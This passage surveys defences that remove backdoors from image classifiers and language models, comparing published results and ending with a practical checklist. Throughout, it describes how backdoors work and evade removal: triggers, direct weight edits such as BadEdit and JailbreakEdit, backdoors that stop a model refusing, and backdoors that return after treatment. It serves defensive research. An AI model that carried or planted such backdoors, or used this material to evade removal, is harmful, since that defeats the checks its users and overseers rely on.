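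| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-resistant | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-resistant | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Signs, original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, pruning-resistant | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The results on signs look worse partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack, so the defence has to restore the right answer, not just avoid one label.

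Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defence would always work. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and the attacker may have placed them near a solution that is accurate on clean data but still contains the backdoor. The researchers suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, but the user would then be training a new model from scratch.

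### Other ways to choose the neurons

Later methods use criteria other than low activity to guess which neurons carry the backdoor. Removing a neuron unrelated to the backdoor only slightly lowers accuracy, so a wrong guess does less harm here than in detection, where it can lead to a false accusation.

**Adversarial neuron pruning** looks for sensitive neurons. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ each between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that most increased the error on clean pictures. Backdoored models failed more easily than clean ones, and they gave most of the misclassified pictures the attacker's label, even though no picture contained the trigger. The changes had apparently activated the backdoor's dormant neurons.

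The method then learns a number m between 0 and 1 for each neuron by minimising

α · L(m, 0) + (1 − α) · max L(m + δ, ξ)

L(m, ξ) is the error on clean pictures when each neuron's weights are multiplied by its m and its bias by 1 + ξ. The first term keeps the model accurate, the second keeps it stable under the worst allowed changes, and α sets the balance between them. The method then removes neurons whose m ends below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean pictures are enough to learn the values of m.

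**Channel Lipschitz pruning** needs no data at all. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so the parts of the network that detect it should react strongly to small changes in the input. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, estimate this from the weights. For each channel k (a convolutional network's counterpart of a neuron), they compute σₖ, the largest singular value of the channel's weights. They remove the channel if

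σₖ > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the same layer. If μ = 1.0, s = 0.2 and u = 3, every channel above 1.6 goes.

On CIFAR-10 this took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Average attack success over seven attacks fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. The main difficulty is choosing u. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general, but the best value for one architecture, VGG-16, was about 9, which would not have worked on the other architectures. Without the trigger, a user can measure how a given u affects accuracy but not how it affects attack success.

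**Reconstructive neuron pruning** trains a model to unlearn its task and then partly relearn it. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first train the model to misclassify 500 clean pictures until it does no better than guessing. This mostly damages the neurons that ordinary pictures use. The backdoor survives, and the damaged model tends to give every picture the attacker's label, so the user can see which label the attack targets.

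The defender then restores accuracy by adjusting only one number between 0 and 1 for each filter. Because nothing else can change, accuracy can recover only through what is left in the network, and the filters whose number drops close to zero are probably the backdoor's. The defender removes those filters from the original model. Against a simple patch trigger, removing 41 neurons reduced attack success from 100% to 0.2%.

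Li and colleagues also built two attacks meant to make backdoor neurons hard to expose. After their defence, these attacks still succeeded 13% and 18% of the time. They acknowledge that the defence works poorly when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data or less, and that it fails on small architectures such as EfficientNet. When the defence used 5,000 clean pictures instead of 500, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to under 30% for some attacks.

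**Sharpness-aware fine-tuning** adjusts a model's weights without deleting any. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, investigated why plain fine-tuning is often so weak. A backdoored model already fits the clean pictures, so its errors on them are small and fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. In one test, 100 rounds of plain fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

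Their method shifts the weights before each step in the direction that increases the error most, then computes the update from the shifted position. In symbols, it looks for weights w that minimise

max L(w + e), over shifts e with √( Σ (eᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ ρ

Dividing by wᵢ lets large weights shift further. Backdoor neurons tend to have large weights, so they change the most. This reduced the same attack's success rate to 4.9%.

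### Why the published scores disagree

All four papers tested their methods on CIFAR-10 with similar networks. The table gives the average attack success that remained after each defence.

| Defence | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 6 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Clean pictures available | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| None | 97.6% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
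| Plain fine-tuning | 12.4% | 36.1% | – | 38.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 39.3% | 56.5% | 21.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 18.2% | 14.3% | 30.1% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | – | 2.8% | – | – |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | – | – | 5.0% | – |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | – | – | – | 2.5% |

Each method outperforms its rivals in the paper that introduced it. Adversarial neuron pruning left an attack success rate of 1.2% in its inventors' tests and 14% to 30% in other teams' tests. One of those later figures, 18.2%, may contain a copying error, because three of the seven results behind it are identical to those of another method. The papers used different attacks, and each team had more reason to tune its own method carefully than its rivals'. A user should expect results closer to those from other teams' tests.

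The averages also obscure failures against individual attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, adversarial neuron pruning left attack success rates of at most 24% for 11 of the attacks but 75% for the twelfth, whose backdoor features closely resemble ordinary ones. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know which of these attacks it contains, if any.

Common benchmarks are meant to make such comparisons fair. The largest, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), runs 20 attacks against 32 defences with shared code. Its 2024 version covers 11,492 pairings across four architectures and four data sets, and the 2025 journal version expands the analysis tools from 18 to 23. Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also work on the benchmark, say it showed that plain fine-tuning works against some attacks but not stronger ones. In their own tests, fine-tuning cut the success rate of one warping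 attack to 1.3%, but an attack that hides its trigger in a picture's low frequencies still succeeded 93.9% of the time.

Abad and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that uneven testing still makes fair comparison difficult. The 2024 benchmark also doesn't show how well defences work against sparse edits, because all 20 of its attacks rely on poisoned data or control of the training rather than on editing a few weights of a finished model.

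### Removing a direct edit

There is less evidence on edited weights. Only one of the 12 attacks Li and colleagues tested perturbs a trained model's weights directly. It succeeded 94.4% of the time without a defence, 23.2% after fine-pruning, and about 1% after adversarial or reconstructive neuron pruning.

Attackers who planned for removal were much more successful. Hong and colleagues reported in 2022 that their handcrafted backdoors evaded many removal and detection methods. DFBA, the data-free attack by Cao and colleagues, evaded all six defences tested in the paper that introduced it, and withstood defences better than the handcrafted attack did.

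Fine-pruning misses an edit if the edited neurons are not among the least active. It should easily remove the plain version of DFBA, whose neurons are the least active, and Cao and colleagues had to alter the attack to withstand pruning. The neurons that Lazarus rewrites may be quite active, so pruning by activity could leave them in place. Pruning by how much each removal changes the predictions should remove them early, since the attackers chose them by the same measure.

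Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even if it updates the edited neurons, because the backdoor may be much stronger than it needs to be. Suppose a trigger adds 40 to the score of the attacker's label, and 10 would be enough to make the model choose that label. If fine-tuning weakens the responsible weights by 5%, the trigger still adds 38.

Larger updates weaken backdoors more but also reduce accuracy more. When Wu and Wang doubled the learning rate of plain fine-tuning, the average remaining attack success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.0%, but the loss of accuracy rose from 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points. Results for the same attack can also vary a lot between models. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated Sparse Backdoor in some models and hardly affected it in others.

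Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* that traditional defences struggle with backdoors that compression activates. A removal method that prunes or fine-tunes the model could even trigger a backdoor designed to respond to that step.

### Language models

Backdoors are harder to remove from language models, and their removal is harder to measure. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of removing attention heads from BERT, a small model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a biblical or poetic style triggered the other.

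After ordinary fine-tuning, the model classified 41.7% of negative reviews with the special structure as positive. The best pruning method reduced this to 31.7%, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate reduced it to 33.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the style trigger, the rate was 35.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 28.1% with the best pruning method and 28.2% with the higher learning rate. Pruning was therefore almost no better than raising the learning rate. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the backdoor, since a clean model would probably also misclassify some reviews rewritten this heavily, but the paper gives no figure for a clean model.

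For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They expected pruning to harm backdoors more than general ability, because a model learns general skills from varied data but a backdoor from a narrow set of examples. They removed half the attention heads or half the feedforward layers and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25.

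| Backdoor | Attack success, unpruned | Attack success, pruned | MMLU, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the model refusing | 21% | 10% (heads), 7% (layers) | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Makes answers negative in tone | 46% | about 26% | about 0.44 |

The unpruned models scored about 0.58 on MMLU. Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the refusal backdoor and fails for the sentiment one. The difference is real but modest. Pruning removed about 42% of the models' MMLU score above guessing level, compared with 43% of the sentiment backdoor's success and 52% to 67% of the refusal backdoor's. Few people would want to use a model that had lost so much ability. The refusal backdoors' success rate averaged only 21% before pruning, so many of them barely worked to begin with.

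When they removed 90%, the sentiment backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, even though MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. The scoring may partly explain this, because another language model judged the tone of answers from models that could hardly function.

More precise pruning gives much better results. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without these strings, and shrinks the weights of neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign when the strings are added. On average, this affects 0.1% of the neurons.

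The paper tested the defence on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, against four attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. Two of the attacks, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, edit the weights directly. Average attack success, measured with the attackers' own triggers, fell from 65.2% to 2.5% with the defence, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. General-purpose pruning left attack success at 29.9%, and quantising to 4 bits, which some users hope will destroy a backdoor, left it at 52.3%. Further training on safety examples left it at 1% to 3% on the Gemma and Qwen models but more than 50% on the two Llama models.

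These results depend on knowing how often the attacker's real trigger works, because the method keeps a string only if it works at least 90% as often. A real defender wouldn't know this rate and would have to guess the threshold. The defender also needs to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, so the method offers little protection against an unexpected payload such as a hidden command.

Locphylax, a 2025 method, avoids this requirement by planting a backdoor of its own. When its developers added a known backdoor to a compromised model, they found that the unknown one came to have a similar internal representation. Fine-tuning the model to ignore the known trigger then also weakened the unknown backdoor. They reported an average attack success rate of about 4% afterwards, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. However, an unknown backdoor of a different kind, such as a sparse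 edit, may not develop a similar representation, so the fine-tuning may not weaken it.

Averaging the weights of several versions of a model weakens their backdoors if each version has a different one. The organisers of Anti-BAD, a competition held in 2025 and 2026, used weighted averaging as their baseline. It scored 81.2 overall, compared with 87.5 for models trained without backdoors. The winning entry scored higher than the clean models, so removing a backdoor does not have to reduce a model's quality.

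### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate after treatment shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may still be there. In 2024 Min and colleagues took image classifiers that various methods had apparently cleaned and trained them further on a very small number of poisoned examples, and the backdoors quickly returned. The researchers attributed this to the cleaned weights having stayed too close to the backdoored ones. The same year, Zhu, the lead author of the sharpness-aware method, and two colleagues found that backdoors often remained dormant in treated models and that a slightly altered version of the original trigger could reactivate them.

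Both findings affect how to read the tables above, which all measure success with the exact trigger the attacker planted. They matter less if the user will never train the model again and the attacker has only one fixed trigger. The risk is greater if the attacker can query the treated model and adjust the trigger, or if the user later fine-tunes the model on unchecked data.

### Removal with a proof

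The cryptographers Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove backdoors that nobody can detect. Their results require the correct answers to follow a known pattern but assume nothing about the suspect model, which the attacker may have designed.

A simple example shows the principle. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer f(x) is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in x are 1, and 0 otherwise. Write ⊕ for adding bits without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. For any other string r,

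f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

Let h be a suspect model that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, including those with the trigger. Instead of asking for h(x), the user draws r at random and computes h(x ⊕ r) ⊕ h(r). Even if the attacker chose x, x ⊕ r and r are each completely random strings, so the chance that h is wrong on either is at most 2ε. If ε is 1%, each answer is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 random draws is wrong less than once in a billion.

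The paper proves two kinds of result, both of which need only black-box access:

- Local mitigation corrects the answer to one input at a time, as in the example. It applies when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs. The user pays for several queries to the model instead of one.
- Global mitigation produces a new model without the backdoors. It applies when the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few odd-or-even rules like the one above largely determine. It costs more computation.

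These conditions exclude most models that people download. Nobody knows a rule for working out the right label for a photograph from the labels of two random pictures, or the right reply to a prompt from the replies to two random prompts. A user who knows that a task is linear could also fit a new model directly with enough correctly labelled data, so the method mainly helps when such data are scarce.

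In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), Gluch and Goldwasser studied hostile inputs to a model that the defender has trained, so their theorems do not directly cover planted backdoors. They proved that, for classifiers, a mitigation defence can be turned into a detection defence and vice versa. For example, a defender who can compute the correct label can detect an attack by checking whether the model's label differs.

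The comparison doesn't work for models that generate text or pictures, because two different answers can both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed generative tasks in which a defender with less data or computing time than the original training needs can mitigate an attack but provably cannot detect it. The tasks are artificial, and the proofs assume strong cryptographic tools, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

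### Choosing a method and judging the result

If a trusted original exists, using it is better than trying to repair a suspect copy. Removal makes sense when there is no clean version, or when the suspect model has useful training that the user can't afford to repeat.

1. **Choose by the data available.** With no data, channel Lipschitz pruning is the natural choice for a convolutional image classifier. With a few hundred clean examples, adversarial or reconstructive neuron pruning becomes possible, and with a few thousand, sharpness-aware fine-tuning. For a language model, the choice depends on whether the user can say which misbehaviour to look for. Fine-pruning is a reasonable baseline for any network whose neurons have clear activity levels.
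2. **Practise on known backdoors.** The user plants several different harmless test backdoors in separate copies of the model, treats the copies in the same way as the original, and measures what is left. If none of 300 triggered inputs succeeds, the true success rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. This result applies only to backdoors like the ones tested, so at least one should be a direct edit instead of the product of poisoned training.
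3. **Try to bring the test backdoors back.** The user varies their triggers slightly and gives the treated copies a short period of poisoned training. A clean model with the same treatment shows how quickly a new backdoor forms. If the old ones return much faster, the method has only suppressed them.
4. **Fix the acceptable loss in advance.** Accuracy is the only thing the user can observe on the suspect model itself, and it is tempting to stop as soon as it drops. The limit should cover everything the model will be used for, including refusals and rare cases, because an average can hide damage to one class or skill.
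5. **Treat the result as a new model.** It has a new hash and needs the usual tests in its final form.
6. **Keep the untreated model for comparison.** If removal worked, the two versions should disagree on triggered inputs. A company that runs a classifier can send each input to both, in isolation, and examine the disagreements. Suppose the treatment changes 2% of ordinary answers. Out of 10,000 inputs a day, about 200 will differ for harmless reasons, so the company should look for a shared pattern, such as the same label or the same small patch. This doubles the running cost, but it can reveal a trigger that no search found.
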